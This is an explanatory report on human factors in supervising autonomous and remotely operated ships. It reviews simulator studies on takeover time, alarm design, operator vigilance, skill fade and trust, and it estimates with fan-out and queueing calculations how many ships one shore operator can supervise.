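
How well people perform when time is short is a separate question from how long they take. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested this in a simulator with 32 people, who were either experienced navigators or video game players. Each of them supervised autonomous ferries from a simulated control centre. The experiment varied five factors, with two settings for each:

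| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skillset | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

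Every participant dealt with two incidents. In the first, which Veitch and colleagues call a handover, the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator. In the second, which they call a takeover, the operator had to detect the event and take control unprompted. Since everyone faced them in that order, any difference between the two could come partly from practice.

Operators who had 20 seconds performed worse than those who had 60, although they were sitting at the controls and knew that they were in an experiment. The result for decision support suggests that software could shorten the two steps that probably take longest, understanding the situation and choosing an action. It is less clear why gamers kept up with navigators, but the task may have rewarded quick use of a screen and controller more than seamanship.

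The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. It had 32 participants and five factors with two settings each, which make 32 combinations, so a design that covers every combination has one person in each. Comparing 20 seconds with 60 then means comparing 16 people with 16 others. Testing whether a short deadline is especially harmful when someone supervises three ships means comparing groups of eight, and a few unusually good or bad operators could change the result.

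An earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, in favour of gamers. It also reported that monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure. In the published version, neither group excelled and monitoring time had only minor effects. The findings on time pressure, number of vessels and decision support appear in both versions, which is a reason to trust them more. Veitch (2023) also released the raw data, including what is needed to calculate performance and reaction time, so others can check the analysis.

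The type of ship limits how far the results apply. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes the university laboratory's simulator, which was set up for the small passenger ferry milliAmpere2. The operator sees a simulated camera view with the speed, heading and number of passengers, and has a control pad for actions such as dropping the anchor or stopping the ferry and holding it in position. If one button can stop the vessel safely, 60 seconds is plenty of time. A loaded container ship has no such button, and its operator would have to choose a manoeuvre and wait for the ship to respond.

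A simulator also lacks commercial consequences. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* (Aarset, 2026) reports that the Norwegian researchers Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, who worked on the simulator experiment, are concerned that operators might hesitate to take control if they are penalised for doing so. Their concern arose from plans for autonomous ferries, monitored from shore, on Norway's Lavik–Oppedal route. They have not measured a delay, but the mechanism is plausible. An operator who has to justify each intervention afterwards may wait to be sure, which lengthens the decision step however good the screen is.

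### How an alert should start a takeover

A good alert attracts the operator's attention and helps them understand the problem sooner. The cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019, with 1,373 people on board. The incident shows what can happen when alerts only attract attention. Porathe (2023) reconstructed the events in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, before investigators had published their final report.

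Between five and nine that morning, the ship's four diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. At 13:37 another alarm came from one of the generators. By 13:58 automatic protection had shut the generators down and the ship was drifting towards the rocks. The crew restarted the engines after about half an hour. By Porathe's account, the ship was then ten minutes and one ship's length from grounding.

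The crew had hours to act, far longer than in any of the takeovers above. But the alarms reported an oil level, and apparently nobody realised that a sudden shutdown would come next. Porathe argues that the system should have let the crew postpone the shutdown, even at the risk of damaging the engines, because sheltered water was only half an hour away.

Several principles in IMO's Code address this kind of failure. If practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. An alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. There should be as few alerts as possible, especially high-priority ones. A sound should lead the operator to the screen that deals with the problem, where the operator should be able to call up the cause and information that helps with the decision. By these standards, giving 18 brief alarms about the same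 oil supply would be poor design, even though each was correct.

The Code also provides for early warning. Its examples of alerts include a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" the conditions for which it was designed, and a ship that detects that it needs to enter a fallback state. An alert at that stage starts the takeover sequence while the software is still in control. If the alert comes only after the software has reached its limit, the operator has less time to take control, because the detection time, and possibly much more, has already passed.

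Existing alarms on ships' bridges often fall short of this. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters recalling their most stressful emergency rated the handover from the watch officer as effective in 27 of 37 cases, but the bridge alarms as effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. A colleague can answer questions and mention something odd that no designer anticipated. A remote operator taking over from software would begin with only the alarms, which would have to replace the human briefing they now supplement.

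Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display for this purpose. In his example, another ship is approaching on the port bow and ought to give way. A chime sounds and the display appears with an orange border, which means that this is a warning and the operator need not act. An icon shows the other ship from the angle at which someone on the bridge would see it. The display also shows the weather, the software's analysis and planned action, and alternatives that the operator can select with a click. The operator takes full manual control only as a last resort.

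The display also counts down to the ship's intended manoeuvre, so the operator knows how much time is available. The masters in the survey hurried to the bridge without knowing whether they had two minutes or ten, but an operator with a countdown can judge whether there is time to check another camera or call the other ship.

Porathe acknowledges that his screen works only if the software has analysed the situation correctly. A clearly presented but wrong analysis could even slow the operator down, because the operator would first have to stop believing it. The paper describes a design concept and reports no trial of how much time the screen saves.

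His second proposal concerns when to send the alert. He says a remote operator may need "six seconds or six minutes" to get back into the loop, depending on how complex the situation is and what the operator has been doing. An operator following an encounter closely might need seconds, while one who has been busy with another vessel probably needs minutes. He therefore suggests scheduling operators at defined readiness levels, each with a maximum response time that the ship's software uses in its planning.

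In the head-on example, an operator who takes six seconds to respond would need a little over half a mile, while one who takes six minutes would need 2.9 miles. If the ship's system had an estimate of the operator's response time, it could alert a busy operator early and avoid interrupting an attentive one about encounters that are still far away. Porathe adds that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. The estimate may also be wrong, and sometimes no operator will respond.

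### What counts as ample time

Under IMO's Code, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Operators should also always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. The software should let them take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption. The Code does not specify any of these times in seconds.

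Porathe notes that the international collision regulations call for action "in ample time" and leave the rest to good seamanship. An officer on the bridge can judge what is ample in each encounter, but a programmer deciding when the software should call for help has to choose a threshold, even if the rules don't give one.

Twenty seconds is not ample time to take control. Operators in the ferry simulator performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and those on inland vessels could need longer than 20 even in simplified scenarios. The simulator experiment tested nothing longer than 60 seconds, so it does not show that 60 is enough for someone already at the controls of a small ferry. A person who has to come from another part of the ship needs about three minutes on average, so many would need more.

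Average takeover time is the wrong basis for a threshold, because a ship that allows only that long will leave a large share of its operators too little time. An approval would need a time within which nearly all operators can take control in a difficult encounter, and none of these studies provides one. The shipowner could obtain it by testing. The Code already recommends that remote operators take part in validating the system in real-case scenarios before certification, and those trials could record the slowest takeovers as well as the typical ones. The owner could then show that the ship's alerts come early enough for even the slowest takeovers.

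The phrase "able and prepared" is stricter than "ample time" and affects where the operator may be. An engineer asleep in a cabin may have ample time to deal with an alarm that gives half an hour's warning, but is hardly prepared to take over at any moment. National administrations will have to decide whether a person on call satisfies the Code for navigation or only for functions that fail slowly.

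Some hazards appear too late for any alert to give the operator ample time. If a small boat comes out from behind a breakwater 300 metres ahead, a ship at 12 knots will reach it in about 49 seconds and must begin turning or slowing well before then. The software must start the manoeuvre itself, and the operator can at best correct it.

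## Attention, skill and trust during long watches

A remote operator may go for weeks without having to intervene. How well they handle the next alert depends partly on whether they have stayed attentive and kept their skills, and on how much they trust the software.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators rather than eliminate them. Designers automate what they can, which is mostly the routine work, and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that may not form a coherent job. These tasks include the hardest cases, which the operator used to prepare for by doing the routine work that is now automated.

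An officer who takes a ship through ordinary traffic every day learns how the ship turns, how fishing boats behave and which radar echoes to doubt. The officer draws on all of this in a rare bad encounter. The supervisor of an autonomous ship may have to handle only the bad encounters, without this daily practice.

Operators lose more skill as the software improves, but the ship can still become safer. Suppose a ship needs help 50 times a year and a well-practised operator mishandles 2% of those cases, or one a year. Better software then cuts the calls for help to one a year, and the operator, now out of practice, mishandles 30% of them. That is about one failure every three years, fewer than before. But the owner may still assume the old 2% rate and underestimate the risk, expecting only one failure every 50 years.

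### Attention, awareness and skill can fail separately

An operator who responds badly after a long quiet period may have lost vigilance, awareness or skill. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. An operator who has lost awareness is "out of the loop" and has lost track of what the ship and its software are doing because the software has been making the decisions. Skill fades over months or years without practice.

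| Problem | What goes wrong in a takeover | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | The operator notices the problem late or not at all | Breaks, shorter watches, more varied work |
| Being out of the loop | The operator notices, but doesn't understand the situation | Regular involvement in decisions, a good briefing, more time |
| Loss of skill | The operator understands, but handles the ship badly | Practice at sea or in a simulator, simpler controls |

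A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. An operator who hasn't handled a ship for five years is out of practice even when well rested, and a captain who has just returned from sea can still doze off at three in the morning.

Porathe points out that being out of the loop may do no harm while the automation works well, and that it will be routine for someone watching several ships. He doubts that operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skill could manage with fully manual controls. They might do better by setting a heading and speed, or by dragging the planned route on the screen around a group of fishing boats. Such controls lower the skill the job requires, which may be easier than preserving a skill that operators almost never use.

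People who work on ships expect these problems to persist when the work moves ashore. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) drew on visits, observations and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mostly around Nordic ferry services. Participants often named declining vigilance, mind-wandering and being out of the loop as risks of passive monitoring, and some navigators thought that skills would fade as interventions became rarer. These findings are informed expectations rather than measurements of performance.

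An earlier study, *From desk to field*, put four master mariners and a ship's engineer through scenarios in which they monitored an uncrewed ship from shore. It identified gaps in the system that made it harder for them to stay aware of the ship's situation. Five participants are enough to reveal a design flaw, but too few to estimate how often operators would lose awareness in service.

### The 70% who missed a drifting compass

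Digital Ship's *A system is only as good as the operator using it* quotes the researcher Jevon Chan on seafarers' attention: "70% of participants failed to react to a simple autopilot failure". The figure comes from his doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024), which reports two experiments in a bridge simulator. In both, 70% of participants missed the fault.

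In each experiment, the ship was on autopilot when its gyrocompass, which gives the autopilot the ship's heading, began to drift. The autopilot followed the compass and took the ship off course, while the heading display still showed the original course. Participants also had paperwork to do, as officers on watch usually do. If they didn't react, an alarm eventually warned them that the ship had strayed too far from its track.

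| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 60 |
| Length of exercise | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Compass drift | 3° a minute, from 9 minutes | 1° a minute, from 12.5 minutes |
| Reacted before the alarm | 8 | 9 |
| Reacted after the alarm | 7 | 9 |
| Did not react | 35 (70%) | 42 (70%) |

The second experiment also appears in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (Chan, Golightly and colleagues, 2025). Half of its participants were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least 12 months at sea. The fastest participant took almost seven minutes to recognise the fault. By the end of the exercise, an uncorrected ship was heading about 17 degrees off its intended course.

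The term "simple autopilot failure" is slightly misleading, because the autopilot was working properly but had bad information. To find the fault, participants had to check the heading against an independent source, such as the second gyrocompass, the satellite position or the clouds outside.

The participants in the first experiment also faced a mechanical fault that moved the rudder to the wrong angle, and 45 of the 50 reacted to it. Chan takes the contrast with the compass fault as a sign of complacency about automation. But the radar showed the turn in the rudder exercise and hid it in the compass exercise, so the compass fault was also harder to see. An operator ashore would find it even harder to detect. If the display in the ROC relies on the same compass as the navigation software, the operator can't independently check the software.

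The response to the alarm is more worrying than the headline figure, because supervised autonomy depends on people responding to alerts. Only about one in six of the participants who had not yet reacted did so when the alarm sounded (seven of 42 in the first experiment and nine of 51 in the second). In the second experiment, the simulator had been sounding routine alarms every five minutes, and the important one came on the same schedule. Participants had some reason to take it for another distraction, but so would an operator in a control room with frequent false alarms.

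The two experiments show that trained seafarers can fail to check an automated system within minutes of starting a watch. They provide little evidence about boredom, because the exercises were short, the participants had work to do, and they were on a ship's bridge rather than in a ROC.

### What half an hour can show

In the ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues, monitoring for 30 minutes rather than five made little difference to performance. This is compatible with Chan's result, because his experiments did not compare longer and shorter periods of monitoring and so can't show whether performance declined over time. People may miss subtle faults from the start, and half an hour of monitoring may make them only slightly more likely to do so.

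A standard navigational watch lasts at least four hours, so half an hour is at most an eighth of it. Volunteers in a simulator also know that someone is observing them and that something will probably happen, while an operator three hours into an ordinary night has good reason to expect that nothing will. On short ferry routes, where Man and Persson put the crossings at 10 to 30 minutes, half an hour covers a whole trip, but a shift consists of many similar trips.

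Chan, Golightly and colleagues argue that a longer exercise might change little, because participants in simulators typically respond within the first ten minutes. That is a reason to doubt that extra time would help people find an existing fault, but it isn't evidence of how they would respond to a fault that began in the fourth hour.

A direct test would introduce the same fault after 20 minutes for one group and after three and a half hours for another. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in missed faults from 50% to 75%, it would need about 60 people in each group, and half of the participants would sit through nearly a full watch. The time this takes may be one reason why researchers test for only half an hour. Until somebody runs such a test, the small effect that Veitch and colleagues found is weak grounds for assuming that operators will stay attentive through a whole watch.

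### Too much trust and too little

An operator who trusts the software too much stops checking it and intervenes late. In *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers & Their Trust*, Chan, Pazouki and Norman (2020) give the example of the ship Priscilla, whose grounding they attribute to fatigue, boredom and complacency about automation, based on findings by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. Because all three were present, it is hard to say how much excessive trust contributed. Man and Persson describe a ferry case in which automated systems changed mode without an alarm during critical approaches and the crew could only react afterwards.

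Too little trust leads to needless intervention. On one hybrid ferry that Man and Persson visited, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. An operator ashore who acted on every alarm would repeatedly interrupt the ship for no reason. Man and Persson found scepticism about remote operation among navigators, but they did not count needless interventions, so how often these would happen is unknown.

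A needless intervention can itself be dangerous. Suppose an autonomous ship turns early to pass behind another vessel. The operator, who doesn't trust the software and is looking at a slightly delayed picture, cancels the turn. The officer on the other vessel saw the first turn, may already have acted on it, and now has to interpret a second one that contradicts it.

Trust in a system's alarms can also differ from trust in its steering. After enough false alarms, an operator may ignore the next one while still assuming that the ship is on course. Both attitudes delay intervention, so simply training operators to trust automation less could make them even more likely to dismiss an alarm.

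In Chan's second experiment, participants who noticed the compass fault reported less trust in the automated systems they had trained with. But they answered after the exercise, so finding the fault may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to look for it. Operators probably need to know when the software tends to fail, and explanations of what it is doing may help them learn this.

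### Keeping operators attentive

Under IMO's Code, watchkeeping duties should be "designed to maintain operational attentiveness". Staffing levels should take account of fatigue and allow enough hours of rest. The Code leaves the shipowner and the national administration to decide how to design an attentive watch.

One option is to give operators more to do, but the work has to involve the ship. Chan, Golightly and colleagues found that the people who completed the most paperwork missed the fault, as did those who completed the least. Comparing the ship's two compasses every ten minutes would have been more useful, because their readings were diverging by one degree a minute and would soon have differed by several degrees.

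Many ships already have a bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer shows no sign of activity for a set time. Chan, Golightly and colleagues suggest that future systems build on it. Pressing a button proves only that the operator is awake, so a better version might require the operator to identify which nearby vessel will pass closest. A wrong answer would show that the operator had lost track of the situation before an emergency arose. This would need testing, because operators could start dismissing frequent questions without thinking about them.

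Porathe proposes scheduling each operator for a mix of port entrances, narrow or congested waters and open-ocean passages. Busy periods would then break up the quiet ones and keep some skills in use. He has not tested this on a working shift.

Shorter watches should reduce fatigue and boredom, but they require more handovers. A ship has six handovers a day with four-hour watches and 12 with two-hour watches. After each one, the new operator starts out of the loop and needs time to catch up. A comparison of five minutes with 30 minutes can't show whether two-hour watches would be better than four-hour ones.

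The evidence is most encouraging for training. Before the second compass experiment, half of the participants watched a five-minute video about situational awareness, complacency and the tendency to trust automation too readily. The other half watched a technical video about autopilots, electronic charts and radar. Fifteen of the 30 people in the first group recognised the fault, compared with three of the 30 in the second.

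That is a large difference for five minutes of training, but showing a video about complacency just before the exercise comes close to telling people to expect a fault. The experiment also had no group without a video. In the first experiment, where nobody saw one, 30% reacted, between the 10% and 50% of the two training groups. The exercises differed too much for a proper comparison, but part of the difference may have come from the technical video making people less watchful. Chan, Golightly and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the benefit lasts. If it fades within a day, a short reminder at the start of every watch would still take little time.

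The video helped much less with diagnosis. Only three of the 60 participants followed the correct procedure to the end, two from the behavioural group and one from the technical group. A reminder can improve the attention needed to notice a problem, but working out the cause takes knowledge and practice. Chan, Golightly and colleagues therefore recommend combining classroom teaching with simulator practice on a variety of system failures. A simulator can give an operator more emergencies in a day than a reliable ship would in years, which makes it the most direct answer to Bainbridge's problem. But none of these studies measured whether such practice improves a takeover months later.

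### Whether remote operators need time at sea

Under the Code, remote operators should be qualified at least to the level required by the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW). They should also have extra training in remote operations, demonstrate that they can do the work, and become familiar with each ship assigned to them. Where a ship has both a crew and a ROC, the crew and the ROC staff should train together for emergencies and system failures.

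In practice, a remote navigator needs time at sea, because seafarers cannot qualify as navigational officers without it. Whether the job itself requires that experience is disputed. Engineers interviewed by Man and Persson said they noticed abnormal sounds and smells before any alarm went off, and navigators argued that collision-avoidance software lacks an experienced mariner's judgement of ambiguous traffic. Someone who has never been to sea may not know what the sensors do not detect.

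But participants in the same study also said that remote work calls for skills that traditional seafaring doesn't necessarily teach, such as digital literacy, remote fault-finding and dividing attention between vessels. Requiring sea time also means recruiting from ships' officers, who are already in short supply.

The experiments don't settle how much sea experience supervisors need. Gamers kept up with navigators in Veitch and colleagues' simulator, which is evidence against a strict sea-time rule for small ferries with simple controls, but much weaker evidence against one for large cargo ships. In Chan's second experiment, the type of video mattered more than rank, and cadets who had seen the behavioural video did about as well as qualified officers who had seen the technical one. But even the cadets had spent a year at sea, so the result shows only that more experience can't replace the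 right training.

Whether operators need sea time probably depends on what they will have to do in the worst cases. If they only choose between safe options that the software has worked out, a good simulator course might be enough. If they may have to bring a damaged ship through traffic in bad weather, the case for sea time is much stronger. Testing people with and without sea time on these worst cases would be more informative than testing them on routine ones.

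The Code is less strict about renewing a certificate than about earning one. At renewal, a national administration may accept remote work in place of sea service. An officer could therefore qualify at sea, move to a ROC at 25 and still hold a valid certificate at 55 without having handled a ship from its bridge since. Today's remote operators can draw on recent experience at sea, but those who spend most of their careers ashore will be less able to. For them, regular simulator tests of rare emergencies would be better evidence of their ability to take control than a certificate first earned decades earlier.

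## One operator supervising several ships

Shipowners want one person ashore to supervise several ships, because moving the crew ashore saves little if every ship still needs its own operator. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, quotes SINTEF researcher Håvard Nordahl as saying ships need to become more independent "so that one crew can oversee multiple vessels".

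A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. If each desk supervises three ships instead of one, the owner needs fewer than one and a half people per ship instead of more than four. Van den Broek (2019) points out in *JIP Autonomous Shipping*, a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, that the owner also has to pay for the centre, the operators' training and the communications link.

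Van den Broek doesn't expect the largest container ships to become autonomous first, because wages are a small part of their running costs. The pressure to share operators is therefore strongest on smaller ships, which often sail near the coast, where they need the most attention.

Sharing one operator among several ships makes the interaction less efficient, because the operator has to reassess each ship's situation on returning to it. The interaction is also less stable, because two ships can need help at once. A slow link usually delays help by seconds, but an operator busy with another ship may be unavailable for minutes.

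### The fan-out estimate

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long the user can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the user then has to spend on it.

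fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a ship can sail for 27 minutes without attention and then needs three minutes of the operator's time, the operator can attend to nine other ships while it sails alone. One operator can therefore supervise an estimated 27 ÷ 3 + 1 = 10 ships.

Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, and nobody can see when an operator stops thinking about one ship and starts on the next. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and how long each robot stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from these.

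A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that simply slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. Halving a ship's speed would double the time it takes to reach each hazard, but also the length of the voyage.

They also warn that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the user must remember the state, mode and abilities of each. If supervising ten ships lengthened each intervention from 3 to 4.5 minutes, the estimate would fall from ten ships to seven.

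### Why ten ships would be too many

Ten ships that each need three minutes of attention in every 30 take up all of one operator's time. The operator can manage them only if they need attention one after another. The operator can schedule routine inspections that way, but problems can arise on several ships at once.

If each ship independently needs attention 10% of the time, two or more of ten ships will need it at once about 26% of the time. With three ships, the figure is about 3%. The real figures would be higher, because a ship still needs attention while it waits, and others may join the queue. The table also gives results from a standard queueing model, in which the operator deals with one ship at a time and the 27 and three minutes are averages of exponentially distributed times.

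| Ships | Two or more need attention, ignoring queues | Two or more need attention, with queues | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 11% | 27% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 6 minutes |

In the head-on encounter, the operator had 75 seconds to begin a turn. With three ships, the average wait for the operator's attention would take more than half of that time, and with ten, the collision would usually happen before the operator looked at the screen. Dealing with the most urgent ship first would help if the alerts show which one it is.

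Research on drones also suggests that simple estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise are too high. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added three kinds of waiting to a model of one person controlling several aircraft: time to reorient and interact, time in the queue, and time lost because the operator no longer understood the situation. The predicted number of aircraft fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness. It fell by 36% even when the operator only had to handle exceptions, which is close to supervised autonomy. Reductions of that size would lower an estimate of ten ships to about three or six, although the percentages may not carry over from drones to ships.

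Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact* that busier operators switched between vehicles less efficiently, so the vehicles waited longer for attention. The queueing model leaves this out, so it may underestimate waiting times.

The number of ships one operator can supervise also depends on how much the operator trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated the number of robots that people could handle. If a ship could sail safely for 27 minutes but its operator felt the need to check after 12, the formula would give five ships instead of ten. Better software wouldn't raise that number until the operator came to trust it.

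By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, using mathematics and simulation, that the maximum team size always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate. But its simulated robots were surveying an area. In that task, a robot that has to wait may simply cover less ground, so an extra survey boat could be worth having even if it sometimes sat idle. A cargo ship waiting for help in a busy strait may hit something, so its owner can't add ships on the assumption that some will have to wait.

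### When every ship has the same problem

The 3% figure for three ships assumes that problems arise independently on each ship. But a gale can push several ships towards the limits of their operational envelopes within the same hour. A failed link at the ROC affects every ship that depends on it, and a software fault can affect every ship running that version.

Suppose three ships each still need attention 10% of the time, but half of this comes from bad weather that affects all three together. They would then all need the operator at once about 5% of the time. If their problems were independent, this would happen only 0.1% of the time, so the shared weather makes it about 50 times as common.

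Giving each operator ships in different seas would reduce the risk from weather. It wouldn't help with a failed link or a software fault, and it would make switching between ships harder, because the operator would have to keep track of several unrelated traffic situations.

When several ships have problems at the same time, the usual solution is to call on a colleague. Krogness reports that in the system SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing, responsibility then passes to another remote crew. This works when the problems are unrelated, but in a gale that affects the whole fleet, the other crew will probably be busy too. The centre therefore needs enough spare operators for its busiest hours.

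### Six ships at one desk

*From desk to field* describes the European Union project MUNIN's 2015 trials of a shore centre for uncrewed bulk carriers. Each operator's workstation covered six ships. Each ship had a dashboard of nine panels with one coloured flag per panel, so an operator had 54 flags to monitor. Green meant normal, yellow meant that something needed attention, and red meant that immediate action was needed. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who could call in a captain or an engineer.

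The five participants worked through five scenarios over two days: two engine faults, a ship that failed to give way, heavy weather, and a precise manoeuvre to meet a boarding crew. One operator missed an alarm while busy with other tasks. Some alarms came late because their thresholds were badly chosen, and a participant complained of not having "a proper time to react".

The team structure also caused delays. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late". The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, then had to work out what was happening from scratch. A more experienced person doesn't help much if they arrive late and know less about the situation than the operator.

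These trials are weak evidence about the right number of ships. Some of the software was unfinished, training time was short, and there was no comparison with operators who had one ship each. Each scenario also centred on a single problem, so the trials didn't test two emergencies at once, though the participants had trouble even without that.

The number six also appears in the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which describes a "six-ships concept" for open sea with little traffic. The operator would spend about ten minutes on each ship, inspecting all six every hour. This schedule leaves no time to deal with a problem or take a break. The review adds that it is difficult to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively with current interfaces.

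### Recovering awareness on demand

Van den Broek argues that an operator supervising several ships should be able to recover awareness of a ship quickly when it needs attention, since the operator can't stay aware of them all by constantly moving from one to the next.

The idea comes from dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place. According to van den Broek, such systems work by themselves 99.99% of the time when the vessel is stationary, yet four operators take turns watching them around the clock. TNO built an "Intelligent Operator Support System" that lets the operator do other work, even away from the bridge. When a situation is complex or critical, the system calls the operator back and shows the relevant information and what has changed in the meantime.

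For a shore centre, van den Broek proposes three kinds of trigger:

- **Planned events:** the ship reaches a point where it usually needs more support, such as the approach to a harbour.
- **Unusual behaviour:** the system detects early signs that the ship isn't behaving as expected.
- **The ship's own doubts:** the ship reports that a sensor is working poorly or that it can't interpret the nearby traffic.

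After any of these, the system helps the operator build a picture of the traffic, assess the risk and decide whether to intervene. Planned events are the easiest to handle because the centre knows about them hours ahead and can stagger them. If two ships are due at their harbours at the same time, the centre can slow one down early.

However, the operator depends on the triggers to reveal problems. In Chan's experiments, the autopilot did not detect the drifting compass, so it would not have alerted anyone. Hourly inspections might catch such a fault, although under the six-ships timetable it could go unseen for 50 minutes. A centre could use triggers for urgent problems and occasional inspections for those that the software misses, but the inspections would again reduce the number of ships each operator could supervise.

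Van den Broek declines to give a fixed number of ships per operator. An operator could supervise many ships while they are all crossing the Atlantic, but perhaps only one when it enters a busy harbour. Talking to other ships and traffic services adds to the workload, and research on naval frigates found that communication is hard to combine with a main task. Van den Broek therefore suggests moving ships between operators as the workload changes, including between centres on different continents.

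When one ship gets into difficulty, Van den Broek would let its operator stay with it and transfer the operator's other ships to someone else. Those ships are running normally, so the new operator has time to get to know them. When two ships are already in trouble, as in the case Krogness describes, one of them has to go to somebody who knows nothing about its situation. Transferring the trouble-free ships early, before a harbour approach or a forecast gale, would make this less common.

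The shore version is a design concept, and the dynamic positioning system it comes from supports the operator of one vessel. Neither shows how quickly a person could recover awareness of one ship after dealing with five others.

### Rules for centres with several ships

IMO's Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It regulates the question through staffing, approval and alerts.

A ROC that operates several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each, setting out the staff that the ship needs. It should also have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every national administration that issued one of those documents must approve. Three manning documents could each require one remote navigator, and only the master plan would show whether the same person was meant to fill all three positions.

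Under the Code, if an administration has approved a centre's operators for one ship, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval when a second ship joins. This wording is cautious, but a review should be routine because a second ship makes simultaneous demands possible for the first time. A third or fourth ship justifies a review just as strongly, since each addition lengthens the queue of demands on the operators. The approval documents should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload, and staffing decisions should account for failures and emergencies as well as normal operation.

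An operator whose screen shows alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship and delegate a ship's alerts to another workstation. An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. If one of them was supervising other ships, someone else has to take over those ships, which implies that the centre has staff in reserve.

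The Code doesn't specify how many ships one master may have, but it says the master should be on board if anyone else is. A single master ashore could therefore be in charge of several ships only if none of them had anyone on board.

### Several ships per operator in 2026

Companies describe services in which people ashore look after more than one vessel, but this doesn't always mean that one person supervises the navigation of several. Massterly's three-vessel trial, for example, involves engineers, not navigators. The Japanese centre at Nishinomiya has supported two ships at once, but that figure is for the whole centre, not for each operator. Haagensen writes that a small onshore team at Ocean Infinity can oversee multiple vessels, "but only if the data flows, processes and decision-making" support it. Haagensen doesn't say how many vessels each person oversees.

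In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published demonstration in which one operator supervised several vessels reliably, with acceptable performance, in realistic conditions. They said most centres still had one operator per vessel, and cited the simulator experiment in which operators did worse with three ferries than with one. They presented their own system as a step towards supervising several vessels, but tested it with only one.

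The company accounts from 2026 show that centres can connect to several ships and that some of the work can be shared. This is useful progress, but the accounts still don't show how well one navigator copes when two ships need help at once.

A convincing demonstration that one operator can supervise several ships would put the same operators in charge of one ship and then three, over full watches in real traffic. It would include unannounced simulated faults, some on two ships at once, and record missed alerts and the slowest responses. Massterly could already compare its engineers' performance with one, two and three vessels, but it can't do the same for navigators until they move ashore.

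## What the operator must be able to see and understand

An operator who turns to a ship after supervising another one, or after a quiet hour, has to work out from a screen what is happening. How well they can do this depends on operational transparency, which is how much of the system's perception, reasoning and plans the display reveals. Van de Merwe notes in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that plans for remote supervision assume people ashore can perceive and understand this information. Even if a ship sends ashore everything its sensors record, the operator may still not understand what is happening.

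### Transparency, explanation, raw data and trust

Explainability concerns the reasons for a decision. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, separate it from transparency, by which they mean sharing what the system perceives and is currently doing. A screen might show that a ship is about to turn 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind another vessel. That tells the operator what the ship will do and roughly why, but not why the software chose to turn rather than slow down.

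An operator may understand why the software chose a route and still not know that it has overlooked a boat. Explainability is therefore not the same as transparency, although usage varies and the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* treats the two terms as near-synonyms.

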